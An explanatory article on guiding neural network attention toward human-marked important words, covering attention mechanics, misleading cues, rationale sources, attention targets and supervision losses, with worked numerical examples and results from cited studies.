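# Guiding neural attention with known important inputs, and whether it turns models away from misleading cues

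## What is neural attention, and what does it mean to guide it?

Attention is a component of many neural networks that sets how much each part of an input contributes to the next step of the computation. In a network that classifies film reviews, the parts are words, and in one that labels photographs, they are regions of the image. The network normally learns these proportions on its own from examples labeled with the right answer. But people often already know which parts matter. For example, a reader can underline the words that make a review hostile. Guiding attention means building this knowledge into the network so that it attends more to the inputs people have marked. Researchers hope this will make the network's answers more accurate and base them on the right evidence rather than on accidental patterns in the training data.

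### Attention in a recurrent network

A recurrent neural network processes a text one word at a time. After each word it computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that depends on the current word and the previous hidden state: $h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a common type designed to retain older information. Early translation networks compressed a whole sentence into one fixed-length vector and translated from that. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected this was a bottleneck for long sentences. They let the network use all the hidden states instead, in proportions it learns.

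For a classifier that takes a single text, *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* uses a simple version of the mechanism, set out in that 2020 paper for LSTMs. A small learned layer gives each hidden state an attention score $e_i$. A function called the softmax turns the scores into attention weights $a_i$, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The weighted sum of the hidden states is the context vector $c$, from which the last layer computes the label:

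$$e_i = v^\top \tanh(W h_i + b), \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}, \qquad c = \sum_i a_i h_i$$

Here $v$, $W$ and $b$ are learned parameters. In translation and in tasks with two texts, the score also depends on a query, a vector that represents the information needed at the current step.

Take the negative review "awful film , truly !", with each punctuation mark counted as a word. The scores below are invented, but they give round numbers:

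| | awful | film | , | truly | ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| attention score | 0.69 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 1.39 | 2.30 |
| exponential of the score | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| attention weight | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The exponentials add up to 20, and dividing each by 20 gives the weights. The exclamation mark has a weight of one half, so half of the context vector comes from its hidden state. Because the weights always add up to 1, raising one lowers the others.

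A hidden state carries information about more than its own word, so we can't conclude that "!" itself makes up half of what the classifier works with. Bahdanau and colleagues ran one network forwards through the sentence and another backwards, then joined their states, so that every position carried information about the whole sentence, but mostly about the nearby words. In such a network, the vector at "awful" may contain some information about the "!" at the end, and the vector at "!" may contain some about "awful". Attention could therefore move from "!" to "awful" while the label still depended on the exclamation mark.

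### Self-attention in a transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, did away with recurrence. In their network, the transformer, attention alone carries information from one position to another. Each position $i$ produces three vectors by multiplying its current representation with learned matrices: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The attention score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is the dot product of the query of $i$ with the key of $j$, divided by the square root of the vectors' length $d_k$. A softmax over all $j$ then yields the weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

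$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from getting too large. If the components of the query and key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a range where its gradients nearly vanish and learning stalls.

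A transformer layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices and attention weights, and the layer joins the heads' outputs. The original model had eight heads per layer. A small network then processes each position separately. Both the attention step and the small network have a residual connection, which adds the step's input to its output, so information already at a position can reach the next layer regardless of the attention weights.

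Much of the research on guided attention uses BERT, a transformer that Devlin, Chang and colleagues first trained to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles (*BERT*, 2018). Others then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of one task. BERT puts an extra position called [CLS], which stands for no word, in front of the first word. A classification layer computes the label from only the [CLS] vector in the final layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the same arrangement and notes that the [CLS] vector discards useful information from other positions and from the intermediate layers.

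The label depends on what reaches [CLS], so researchers usually guide the weights that [CLS] gives to the words, according to *BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The five weights in the example can represent one such set if we ignore the weight that [CLS] gives to itself. But the smaller version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it has 144 such sets for a single review. An early layer can copy information about "!" into the vector at "awful", and [CLS] can collect it from there in the last layer. The last layer's weights would then show attention on "awful", even though [CLS] is collecting information about "!".

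### How a misleading cue gets in

In the example, the marked inputs are "awful", which expresses the judgement, and "truly", which strengthens it. Together they receive 0.30 of the attention. The exclamation mark receives 0.50, although people also put exclamation marks after praise. Suppose the training set contained 100 negative and 100 positive reviews, and "!" happened to occur in 90 of the negative ones and 10 of the positive ones. The exclamation mark would then be a misleading cue, an input feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not a reason for it. Misleading cues are also called spurious correlations or shortcuts.

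Ordinary training has no defence against this. To train a network is to adjust its parameters until the average loss, a measure of error, is as small as possible on the training examples. For the usual loss in two-way classification, as Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, explain, the best possible output is the probability of the label given the input, *as the training data have it*. For a network that had only the exclamation mark to go on, this would be

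$$p(\text{negative} \mid !) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

That is a large reduction in loss for one character. The words could predict the label even better, but reviewers express contempt in many ways, and a small training set has only a few examples of each, while the exclamation mark always looks the same. If a rule based on the words and a rule based on the cue fit the training examples equally well, their loss is also equal, so minimizing it doesn't favor the words. Earlier work cited in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) found that language models like BERT come to rely on such cues during fine-tuning.

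The standard safeguard is to test the network on examples it has not seen. This catches a network that has merely memorised its training set, but not one that relies on the exclamation mark, because reviews set aside from the same collection follow the same pattern. A classifier that used only "!" would be right about 90 per cent of the time on them too. Researchers call test data from the same collection in-domain. Out-of-distribution data come from another source or follow other regularities, as when a network trained on film reviews has to judge restaurant reviews. On a site where the pattern was reversed, with "!" in 90 per cent of the praise and 10 per cent of the complaints, the same classifier would be right 10 per cent of the time. But a change of source helps only if the cue changes with it. If angry diners used exclamation marks as much as angry filmgoers, testing on restaurant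 reviews would not reveal the problem.

Herrewijnen and colleagues planted a cue of this kind in a quarter, half or three quarters of a set of 500 film reviews. The punctuation gave away the label, with "!" put in positive reviews and "?" in negative ones (the reverse of the example). They tested the trained models on reviews with the cue, unaltered reviews, and reviews in which the cue pointed to the wrong label (a flipped-cue test). The table gives F1 scores for BERT and DeBERTa, a related model, both without guidance. F1 combines two kinds of error into a number between 0 and 1, and the scores are averaged over the two labels and three training runs.

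| Model | Training reviews with the cue | Test: cue present | Test: unaltered | Test: cue flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 25% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| BERT | 50% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| BERT | 75% | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| DeBERTa | 25% | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| DeBERTa | 50% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| DeBERTa | 75% | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.05 |

When three quarters of its training reviews contained the cue, BERT was perfect on reviews where the cue held, little better than chance without it, and almost always wrong when it was flipped. DeBERTa's last row is in a way more worrying. Its score of 0.88 on unaltered reviews means the model had learned to classify by the words, so a test on clean data would have raised little suspicion. Yet when the words and punctuation disagreed, the model nearly always followed the punctuation.

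### Explanations that look right and explanations that are right

Attribution methods could help catch this without anyone having to guess the cue in advance, because they estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. The simplest method uses the attention weights as the estimates. Gradient methods calculate how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in each input. SHAP, which Herrewijnen and colleagues used, hides words in many combinations and scores each word by the average difference its presence makes to the output.

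These methods differ in how much of the network they cover. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) distinguish local methods, which describe a single layer, from global ones, which cover several layers or the whole model. The top layer's attention weights are a local measure. Attention rollout is a global one, because it combines the weights layer by layer from the bottom up. If an early layer has copied "!" into the vector at "awful", a global method might detect it.

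An explanation can be good in two quite separate ways, and Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, keep them apart. It is plausible if it resembles human reasoning, and faithful if it reflects what actually influenced the prediction. The weights in the example, with 0.50 on an exclamation mark, are implausible. They may well be faithful, and in that case they are useful, since they expose the fault. Now suppose that someone trains the network until "awful" and "truly" have 0.40 each. The explanation has become plausible. Whether it is faithful depends on whether the exclamation mark still influences the label, and the new weights cannot settle that. (How far attention weights explain decisions even in unguided models is a long-running dispute.)

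### Two ways to guide, and three things to check

There are two main ways to guide attention. Attention supervision, which many papers call attention regularisation, adds a term to the training loss that pulls the attention weights towards the marked inputs. Direct stimulation changes the attention scores or weights by a fixed rule that favours the marked inputs, with no target to match. In a language model that is already trained, this is usually called attention steering. Both ideas predate current models. The survey *Attention in Natural Language Processing* (Galassi, Lippi and Torroni, 2019) describes training attention on a known distribution of weights, and also adding a given value to the scores before the softmax when the relevant position is known in advance.

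Supervision needs marks on the important words only in the training examples, and the network must then find such words in new texts by itself. A rule that raises the weight of marked inputs needs those marks every time it runs.

With either route, it is easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. One question is whether the attention moved. Herrewijnen and colleagues measure this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen marked word has more attention than a randomly chosen unmarked one. The example has six such pairs. "Awful" has more attention than only the comma, and "truly" has more than the comma and "film", so the AUC is 3/6, or 0.50, no better than random order. If each marked word had an attention weight of 0.40, the AUC would be 1.

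Accuracy is measured by counting right answers, both in-domain and out-of-distribution, and it need not track attention. An extra term in the loss might improve a model simply by making it harder to memorise the training set, whichever words the term favoured. Conversely, where the test data contain the cue, a model that stops using the exclamation mark loses a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time, so its in-domain score may fall just as it begins to rely on the words.

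Ferreira and colleagues argue that a change in the guided attention is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model relies more on the marked words, and that other attribution methods, which the training did not target, should also show the change. A more direct test of whether the model still uses the cue is to alter the cue and see whether the answer changes. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this for models that have to name the faulty step in a record of work. It takes the cases in which the model chose the step the cue pointed to, moves the cue to another step while leaving the error in place, and counts how often the answer moves with the cue. A low count does not show that the model ignores the cue, because moving the cue may make its answers less accurate without making them follow it. The paper therefore also reports the change in accuracy.

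## Where does the knowledge of which inputs matter come from?

Both attention supervision and direct stimulation need marks showing which inputs matter. A person can make them by reading each training text or by drawing up one word list for the whole task. Instruments can record them from readers' eye movements or brain activity, and a program can derive them from the model's own behaviour. Some of these sources double the cost of a dataset, while others take a few minutes of computing. But marks derived from the model may include the misleading cue that guidance is supposed to remove.

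### Marking each text by hand

The most direct source is an annotator who highlights a rationale, the words that justify the label. In *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2018), five students did this for 200 reviews in each of six tasks, such as judging whether a guest liked a hotel's location. They looked for short, coherent rationales that were still enough to support the label, typically highlighting 13 to 18 words in a hotel review of about 150. Highlighting roughly doubles the cost of annotation, according to earlier work that Bao and colleagues cite.

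Annotators can also explain a label in a sentence of their own. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2022), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained a model to attend to the words that appear in such explanations. The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For the pair "a big dog catches a ball on his nose" and "a big dog is sitting down while trying to catch a ball", one annotator explained that nothing indicates the dog is sitting down. This explanation marks "dog" as important along with "sitting" and "down", though only the last two determine the label. The method also requires someone to write an explanation for every example.

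Some tasks come with marks that people made for other purposes. Bao and colleagues mention that earlier researchers trained the attention of translation networks on word alignments, which record the source word behind each translated word. When a network translates "white house" as "maison blanche", the attention target for "maison" is "house". They also mention event detection, where the marks are an event's arguments, the words for those involved, such as "police" and "suspect" in "police arrested the suspect". Such marks are easy to get where alignment software or an annotated collection of events already exists, but they don't help with film reviews.

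### Asking readers what they attended to, or measuring it

Chriqui, Yahav and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Human and Machine Attention for Enhanced Supervised Learning*, use what they call self-perceived attention, which in practice is close to a rationale. Crowd workers highlighted the words in restaurant reviews that they felt conveyed the sentiment. In "Will definitely be going back to this place!", one worker chose "definitely be going back". About three people marked each review, and a word that all three chose counted three times as much as a word only one chose.

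The best version of the method, HuMAL, adds a loss that pulls the attention in BERT's last layer towards these marks. Chriqui and colleagues scored it by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive review above a random negative one. With 250 training reviews, only 1 per cent of them (two or three reviews) from the rarer class, the marks raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.84. With 250 balanced reviews, the AUC was already 0.98 without the marks, which left little room for improvement, and adding them didn't change it.

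Their other task was to tell from Facebook posts whether the writer was an introvert or an extrovert. The annotators had studied psychology, yet their majority verdict matched the users' own descriptions in only 124 of 250 cases, no better than chance. Chriqui and colleagues then kept only the marks of annotators who agreed with the label. On balanced data labelled by the users themselves, guiding BERT with these marks raised its AUC from 0.64 to 0.75. It is odd that people who couldn't do the task could pick out useful words. The comparison was with plain BERT rather than BERT guided towards random words, so the extra loss term alone may explain some of the gain.

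Eye trackers and electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp, collect data from readers without asking them anything, but they need special equipment. Chriqui and colleagues describe an experiment in which McGuire and Tomuro trained BERT's attention on such recordings, averaged over 12 readers. The attention became more human-like, but accuracy at judging sentiment did not change significantly, possibly because the readers were reading normally rather than judging sentiment. In normal reading, people linger on words that are long, complex or ambiguous, so they may well spend longer on "cinematographic" than on "bad".

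### Why a highlight is not yet an attention target

Bao and colleagues argue that even careful highlights make poor targets for attention, because highlighting only marks words as important or not, while attention can give each word a different weight. For example, an annotator judging a hotel's cleanliness highlighted "not the cleanest rooms but bed was clean and so was bathroom", which treats "so" as being as important as "clean". Annotators also differ in what they highlight, and they don't choose words to suit a particular network.

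To see what good attention looks like, Bao and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 14,000 to 150,000 labelled hotel reviews per task and recorded the attention weights the networks learned, which they call oracle attention. The cosine distance between the oracle attention and the highlights was between 0.52 and 0.59, where 0 means two sets of weights have the same proportions and 1 means they don't overlap at all.

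Nobody has an oracle for a task with only 200 labelled examples. Bao and colleagues therefore learned how to turn rationales into attention on a task with plenty of data, and carried the mapping over:

1. They trained a classifier on tens of thousands of beer reviews, rated for look, aroma and palate. Its attention weights served as the answers for step 3.
2. An existing program picked out rationales in the beer reviews, since highlighting so many by hand would have cost too much.
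3. Another network learned to predict the attention weights from the rationales and the text. An additional loss made the representations of beer and hotel reviews hard to tell apart, so that the mapping would work on both.
4. They gave this network the students' highlights on 200 hotel reviews. It returned graded weights, which they used as attention targets for a new hotel classifier.

The table shows the new classifier's accuracy in per cent. In every row, the classifier started from what had been learned on the beer reviews and was trained on the same 200 labelled hotel reviews.

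| Attention target | Location | Cleanliness | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80.42 | 86.95 | 87.37 |
| human highlights as they stand | 82.10 | 87.15 | 86.40 |
| highlights after the mapping | 84.52 | 90.66 | 89.93 |
| oracle attention | 85.43 | 92.09 | 92.42 |

The raw highlights added 0.3 points on average, and the mapped ones added 3.5. The mapping also roughly halved the distance to the oracle. If highlighting doubles the cost of labelling a review, 200 highlighted reviews cost about as much as 400 labelled ones. A classifier trained without highlights needed 800, 3,100 and 1,900 labelled reviews to do as well on the three tasks, so highlighting saved money, at least for someone who already had the beer reviews.

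However, the oracle learned where to attend from labels alone. If a misleading cue had been present throughout the large dataset, the oracle might have attended to that as well. We can't determine from the in-domain test reviews whether this happened.

### Missing words, unhelpful rationales and disagreement

An annotator may also leave out something the model needs. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, studied this by showing BERT only the words annotators had highlighted. One of their datasets, MultiRC, asks whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true. BERT was right 68 per cent of the time with the full passage and 74 per cent with only the highlighted words. This advantage disappeared once they had randomly removed about 40 per cent of the highlighted words, whereas adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. It seems better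 for annotators to mark too many words than too few.

People can leave out important evidence when they write rationales. One example comes from FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. The claim was that the company Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The passage settles the question by stating that the company belongs to the Wanda Group, but the human rationale didn't include that statement.

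About a quarter of the MultiRC rationales led BERT to a wrong answer when it saw nothing else. Carton and colleagues tried leaving such rationales out of training. Their models predict a rationale first and then hide the other words or tag each word as important or unimportant, rather than guiding attention weights. Leaving out the unhelpful rationales lowered the best model's accuracy from 71.2 to 71.0 per cent on MultiRC, from 91.5 to 90.6 on FEVER, and from 90.1 to 88.8 on E-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs like the one about the dog. The models also became worse at predicting the helpful rationales, possibly because they had fewer to learn from. A rationale that a model can't yet use may therefore still help train it.

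On E-SNLI, BERT was less accurate with the human rationale alone (74 per cent) than with the full text (90 per cent). Some of that loss may have occurred because BERT had never seen texts with most of their words missing. After Carton and colleagues trained it on such texts too, it was right nearly every time, which they found suspicious. Human rationales can themselves introduce a misleading cue. The annotators had followed different instructions for different labels, so their choice of words to highlight probably gave the label away.

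Annotators also disagree. In *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (2025, revised 2026), Liu had three trained annotators pick the three most important words in each of 100 short sentences from film reviews. Their agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement falls as texts get longer, and Chriqui and colleagues found that HuMAL helps less when agreement is lower.

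### Word lists, and a way to correct them

A word list spares annotators from reading individual texts. Choi, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Less is More*, calculated that highlighting words in every review in IMDB, a large set of film reviews, would mean considering about 5 million word occurrences, but only 124,000 different words. If a sentiment dictionary already exists, nobody has to make a list. Lists can also hold expert knowledge. To help a model distinguish easily confused criminal charges, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *From Graph to Word Bag*, used a graph of legal concepts to choose keywords for each charge, then used those keywords to supervise attention.

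But a list takes no account of context. Choi and colleagues give the example "this place is small and crowded but the service is quick", which has a negative label. A dictionary marks both "crowded" and "quick", although only "crowded" supports the label. Their method, SANA, starts from the list and tests each marked word with a counterfactual, a what-if question about the model:

1. Train a network with attention supervision, using the list as it stands.
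2. For one marked word in one text, set the attention weight to zero, rescale the other weights so that they sum to 1, and compute the prediction again.
3. Measure the change in the prediction by the total variation distance, half the sum of the changes in the class probabilities.
4. If the change is below 0.3, halve the mark on that word in that text.
5. After testing every marked word, retrain with the new marks, and repeat for up to five rounds.

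Suppose the network gives the example an 80 per cent probability of being negative. That probability falls to 70 per cent without attention on "quick" and to 40 per cent without attention on "crowded". The distances are 0.10 and 0.40, so SANA halves the mark on "quick" and keeps the one on "crowded".

On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, a recurrent network reached 83.96 per cent accuracy unguided, 85.12 with the dictionary and 85.72 with SANA. On a smaller set of posts about hockey and baseball, where the list consisted of names, the figures were 86.04, 87.19 and 89.13. Choi and colleagues also tried SANA without human knowledge, using the unguided network's own attention as the starting marks. Accuracy on SST-2 was then 84.35 rather than 85.72, so the dictionary contributed something.

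They conclude that asking people for less can work better than asking for more, but their evidence is rather thin. They had highlights for only 500 IMDB reviews, and with those 500 the individual highlights beat the plain word list. SANA's advantage came from using thousands of further reviews that nobody had highlighted.

SANA can only weaken marks on words or symbols already in the dictionary. This prevents an exclamation mark that isn't in the dictionary from becoming a target, but it also leaves important words unmarked if the dictionary omits them. The test also measures what the network uses, whether or not it should. If the network wrongly relied on "quick", the prediction would change a lot and "quick" would keep its full mark.

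### Targets made without people

That last weakness matters more when the model's behaviour is the only source of the marks. The simplest method is to hide a word and see whether the prediction changes. Feng, Lin and Ma (2023), in *Perturbation-based Self-supervised Attention for Attention Bias in Text Classification*, object that a text with a hidden word looks unlike the training data, which can make unimportant words seem important. They blur the words instead. A network represents each word by a list of numbers, its embedding. Feng and colleagues add random noise to all the embeddings at once and search for the largest noise level $\sigma_i$ for each word that leaves the network's internal representation of the text and its prediction almost unchanged. A word that tolerates a lot of noise gets a low target:

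$$\alpha'_i = 1 - \frac{\sigma_i}{\max_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \tilde\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(\alpha')$$

Here are invented noise levels for the review from the previous section, in a network that has learned to rely on the exclamation mark:

| | awful | film | , | truly | ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tolerated noise $\sigma_i$ | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| $\alpha'_i$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
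| attention target | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The exclamation mark gets the highest attention target because a little noise there changes the prediction. Training the network on this target would keep its attention on the cue.

The method raised average accuracy across seven datasets from 82.20 to 83.65 per cent for a recurrent network and from 91.71 to 92.55 per cent for BERT. For most of the datasets, computing the targets took less than 15 minutes on two graphics cards. The quality of the targets depends on the model that produces them. When Feng and colleagues trained BERT on a very small part of the data, it performed so poorly that its targets were of little use. They present the method as a remedy for spurious correlations, but they tested it only in-domain.

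Liu's method, AttCal, relies on feedback from the task during training. It deletes a few words at a time, choosing those with high attention more often. A small helper network, trained on the same labels, measures how far each deletion shifts the text's representation. The method then increases attention to words whose deletion causes a large shift, with a penalty if the deletion makes the classification worse. It updates only 3.2 per cent of the parameters of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and uses less than half the memory of full fine-tuning. The language model Llama3-8B went from 75.2 to 84.0 per cent on SST-2. But deleting a misleading cue that separates the labels would also shift the representation, so this method too could increase attention to the cue.

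The evidence is weaker with RoBERTa. In one experiment on SST-2, Liu reports 91.33 per cent for AttCal, 90.38 for the unguided model and 85.27 for SANA. In another experiment with the same model and dataset, AttCal scores only 87.0. The gap between the two AttCal scores is much larger than AttCal's lead over the unguided model. SANA's low score is also hard to interpret, because Choi and colleagues designed SANA for a recurrent network with a single attention layer.

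Language models can also mark which inputs matter, for instance by labelling pairs of causally related words. For photographs, *Learning to Look* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to produce attention maps that would otherwise need an expert.

Automatic marks can also reflect the make-up of a dataset. If 90 of 100 court records concern theft, and a program marks the words that best predict the charge, most of its marks may relate to theft cases. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *De-biased Attention Supervision for Text Classification with Causality*, identify this label bias as one reason why attention supervision can lower accuracy in specialised fields. They also find a bias in how widely words occur, since some appear under many labels and others under only one. Choi, Park and Hwang give a similar example for images. A photograph of a zebra seems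 decisive for recognising a visit to the zoo, but its mark should be lower because it also fits many other kinds of event.

Wu and colleagues correct the label bias with backdoor adjustment, which estimates an effect separately for each value of a distorting factor and then averages the results. They correct the other bias by subtracting the word's direct effect on the label. On medical and legal texts, these corrections improved accuracy and made the attention more coherent. In Liu's comparison on news and film reviews, the same method beat the unguided model on IMDB, by 88.32 to 86.28 per cent, but fell slightly below it on the other two datasets. Those collections have roughly equal numbers of each label, so there was little label bias to correct.

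## How is a network trained to attend to the marked inputs?

In attention supervision, training minimises the sum of two losses. The task loss is the usual one, for wrong labels. The attention loss measures how far the attention weights are from a target based on the marks:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{attention}}$$

The loss weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the marks guide attention. The marks are used only during training, and not every training text needs them. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) used online posts in which annotators had highlighted words only if the post was offensive or hateful. They left out the attention loss for the harmless posts.

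### Turning marks into a target

A highlight marks each word as 1 or 0, but attention weights have to sum to 1. Stacey and colleagues use the simplest conversion, which divides each mark by the number of marked words. For the review "awful film , truly !", with "awful" and "truly" marked, the target weights are 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.

The other common conversion applies a softmax to the ones and zeros. Each marked word then gets $e/(2e+3) = 0.32$ and each unmarked word gets 0.12. A network that matched this target perfectly would still give 0.36 of its attention to unmarked words, including 0.12 to the exclamation mark.

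The two targets differ more in longer texts. The film reviews that Herrewijnen and colleagues used average 489 tokens (words or pieces of words), 33 of them marked. Division gives all the attention to those 33. The softmax, which Herrewijnen and colleagues chose, gives them only about 0.16 of it in total, because each of the 456 unmarked tokens also gets a small share. Spreading attention evenly would give them 0.07, so the softmax target requires only a modest change. Dividing the marks by a number called a temperature before the softmax can sharpen the target. At a temperature of 0.2, "awful" and "truly" would each get 0.495. Eilertsen and colleagues report that the researchers who built the HateXplain collection of hate speech averaged several annotators' marks and then applied a softmax with a temperature.

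Eilertsen and colleagues skip the conversion and compare the weights with the raw marks 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. Weights that sum to 1 cannot match two ones, so this loss never reaches zero. It is still smallest when the two marked inputs each have a weight of 0.5, so training moves the weights towards the same values as the divided target does.

Splitting words into tokens slightly distorts the target attention. Models like BERT split rare words into several tokens, and if every token of a marked word is marked, a three-token word gets three times the target attention of a single-token word.

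### Measuring the mismatch

In the table, $a_i$ is the attention weight of word $i$, $t_i$ is its target, $n$ is the number of words and $M$ is the set of marked words. The table shows five losses applied to the running example, where the weights are 0.10, 0.15, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.50 and the targets are 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.

| Loss | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| summed squared error | $\sum_i (a_i - t_i)^2$ | 0.525 |
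| mean absolute error | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lvert a_i - t_i \rvert$ | 0.28 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | $\sum_i t_i \ln (t_i / a_i)$ | 1.263 |
| attention mass off the marks | $\sum_{i \notin M} a_i$ | 0.70 |
| order loss | $\sum_{i \in M} \min\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\max_{j \notin M} a_j} - 1,\ 0\right)^2$ | 1.00 |

Large gaps dominate the squared error. The exclamation mark alone contributes $0.5^2 = 0.25$, almost half the total. Many papers divide the sum by $n$, which gives 0.105 here and much smaller numbers for long texts.

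The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Words with a target of zero add nothing to it, which leaves $0.5 \ln 5 + 0.5 \ln 2.5$. Unmarked words still affect it indirectly, because any attention they receive is taken from the marked words. Some papers instead use the cross-entropy $-\sum_i t_i \ln a_i$, which is 1.956 here. It exceeds the divergence by 0.693 regardless of the network's attention, so both train the network identically.

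The absolute error is often a rescaled version of the mass off the marks. In the example, both marked words are below their targets and all the others are above theirs. Each group is off by 0.70 in total, so the mean absolute error is $2 \times 0.70 / 5$. This relationship no longer holds once a marked word exceeds its target. If "truly" had 0.95 and "awful" 0.05, the mass off the marks would be zero, but the absolute error would still be 0.18.

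Order loss is the most lenient. It compares each marked word with the unmarked word that has the most attention. "Awful" has a fifth of the weight of "!" and "truly" has two fifths, so the loss is $0.8^2 + 0.6^2$. The loss falls to zero as soon as both marked words have more attention than any unmarked word. With weights of 0.26, 0.15, 0.05, 0.29 and 0.25, it is zero even though the exclamation mark keeps a quarter of the attention. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) include order loss in their comparison of losses in *ER-Test* and think it is especially useful when the marks are unreliable.

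### How the losses move the attention

Training can change the weights only through the attention scores. The softmax determines how the weight of word $i$ responds to the score of word $j$:

$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial e_j} = a_i(\delta_{ij} - a_j)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Combining this with each loss gives its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the score rises. For the divergence, almost everything cancels:

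$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{KL}}}{\partial e_j} = a_j - t_j$$

For the summed squared error, the weight itself remains as a factor in front:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{SE}}}{\partial e_j} = 2a_j\Big[(a_j - t_j) - \sum_i a_i(a_i - t_i)\Big]$$

In the example, the sum in the brackets is 0.175, and the gradients are as follows. Training moves each score against its gradient, so a score with a negative gradient rises.

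| | awful | film | , | truly | ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| attention weight | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| gradient of the divergence | −0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.30 | 0.50 |
| gradient of the squared error | −0.115 | −0.008 | −0.013 | −0.19 | 0.325 |

The divergence raises the score of "awful" the most, because "awful" is furthest below its target. The squared error raises the score of "truly" more than that of "awful", even though "awful" is further below its target. It also slightly raises the scores of "film" and the comma, which are already above their targets, because they exceed them by less than "!" does.

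The factor $a_j$ matters most when a marked word gets almost no attention. Suppose "awful" had a weight of 0.001 and the weight it lost went to the exclamation mark. The gradient at "awful" would be −0.499 for the divergence but about −0.0016 for the squared error, which is some 300 times weaker, so the word's weight would barely rise at first. The absolute error, the mass off the marks and the order loss all have the same weakness. In a review of 489 tokens, uniform attention gives each token 0.002, so training on long texts starts with weights about this small.

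The divergence also has a drawback. If an annotator marks a comma by mistake and the network rightly ignores it, the divergence pushes the comma's score up at nearly full strength.

All these attention losses depend on the queries and keys of the guided head and on the layers below it. They have no gradient for the value vectors in the guided layer, which carry the information that the head passes on, or for the classification layer, which turns that information into a label. Only the task loss trains those parts. A falling attention loss therefore shows that the attention weights have moved, but it does not ensure that the label depends on "awful".

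Experiments haven't shown any one loss to be best. In translation, as described below, cross-entropy did slightly better than squared error, whereas Stacey and colleagues found that squared error beat the divergence. Joshi and colleagues got their best results for sentiment with the absolute error. They suggest that marked words are not equally important, so a loss that requires equal weights makes the model overconfident, while order loss gives it too little to learn from. This seems reasonable but explains little about attention, because supervising attention with any of their six losses gave similar accuracy, between 94.8 and 96.7 per cent, when they trained on short film reviews and tested on long ones. The choice mattered more when they applied the same losses to a gradient-based importance measure. Herrewijnen and colleagues also found no loss that was best overall, though DeBERTa sometimes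 failed to learn the task with order loss.

### Translation: a target for every output word

Researchers first worked with recurrent networks that had a single attention layer, so it was clear which weights to guide. In 2016, two groups supervised attention in Chinese–English translation, using word alignments to mark the important inputs. In *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention*, Liu, Utiyama and colleagues (2016) argue that the network needs this help because it has to compute its attention weights before it produces the next English word, and so without information about what that word will be. Alignment software uses both complete sentences, and its alignments are much better.

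Each English word needs its own target over the Chinese words. If the software linked an English word to several Chinese words, Liu and colleagues split the target evenly among them. If it linked the word to none, they copied the target of the nearest aligned word. They compared three losses on the development set using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. Cross-entropy scored highest at 40.0, followed by a loss based on multiplying weights and targets at 39.6 and squared error at 39.4.

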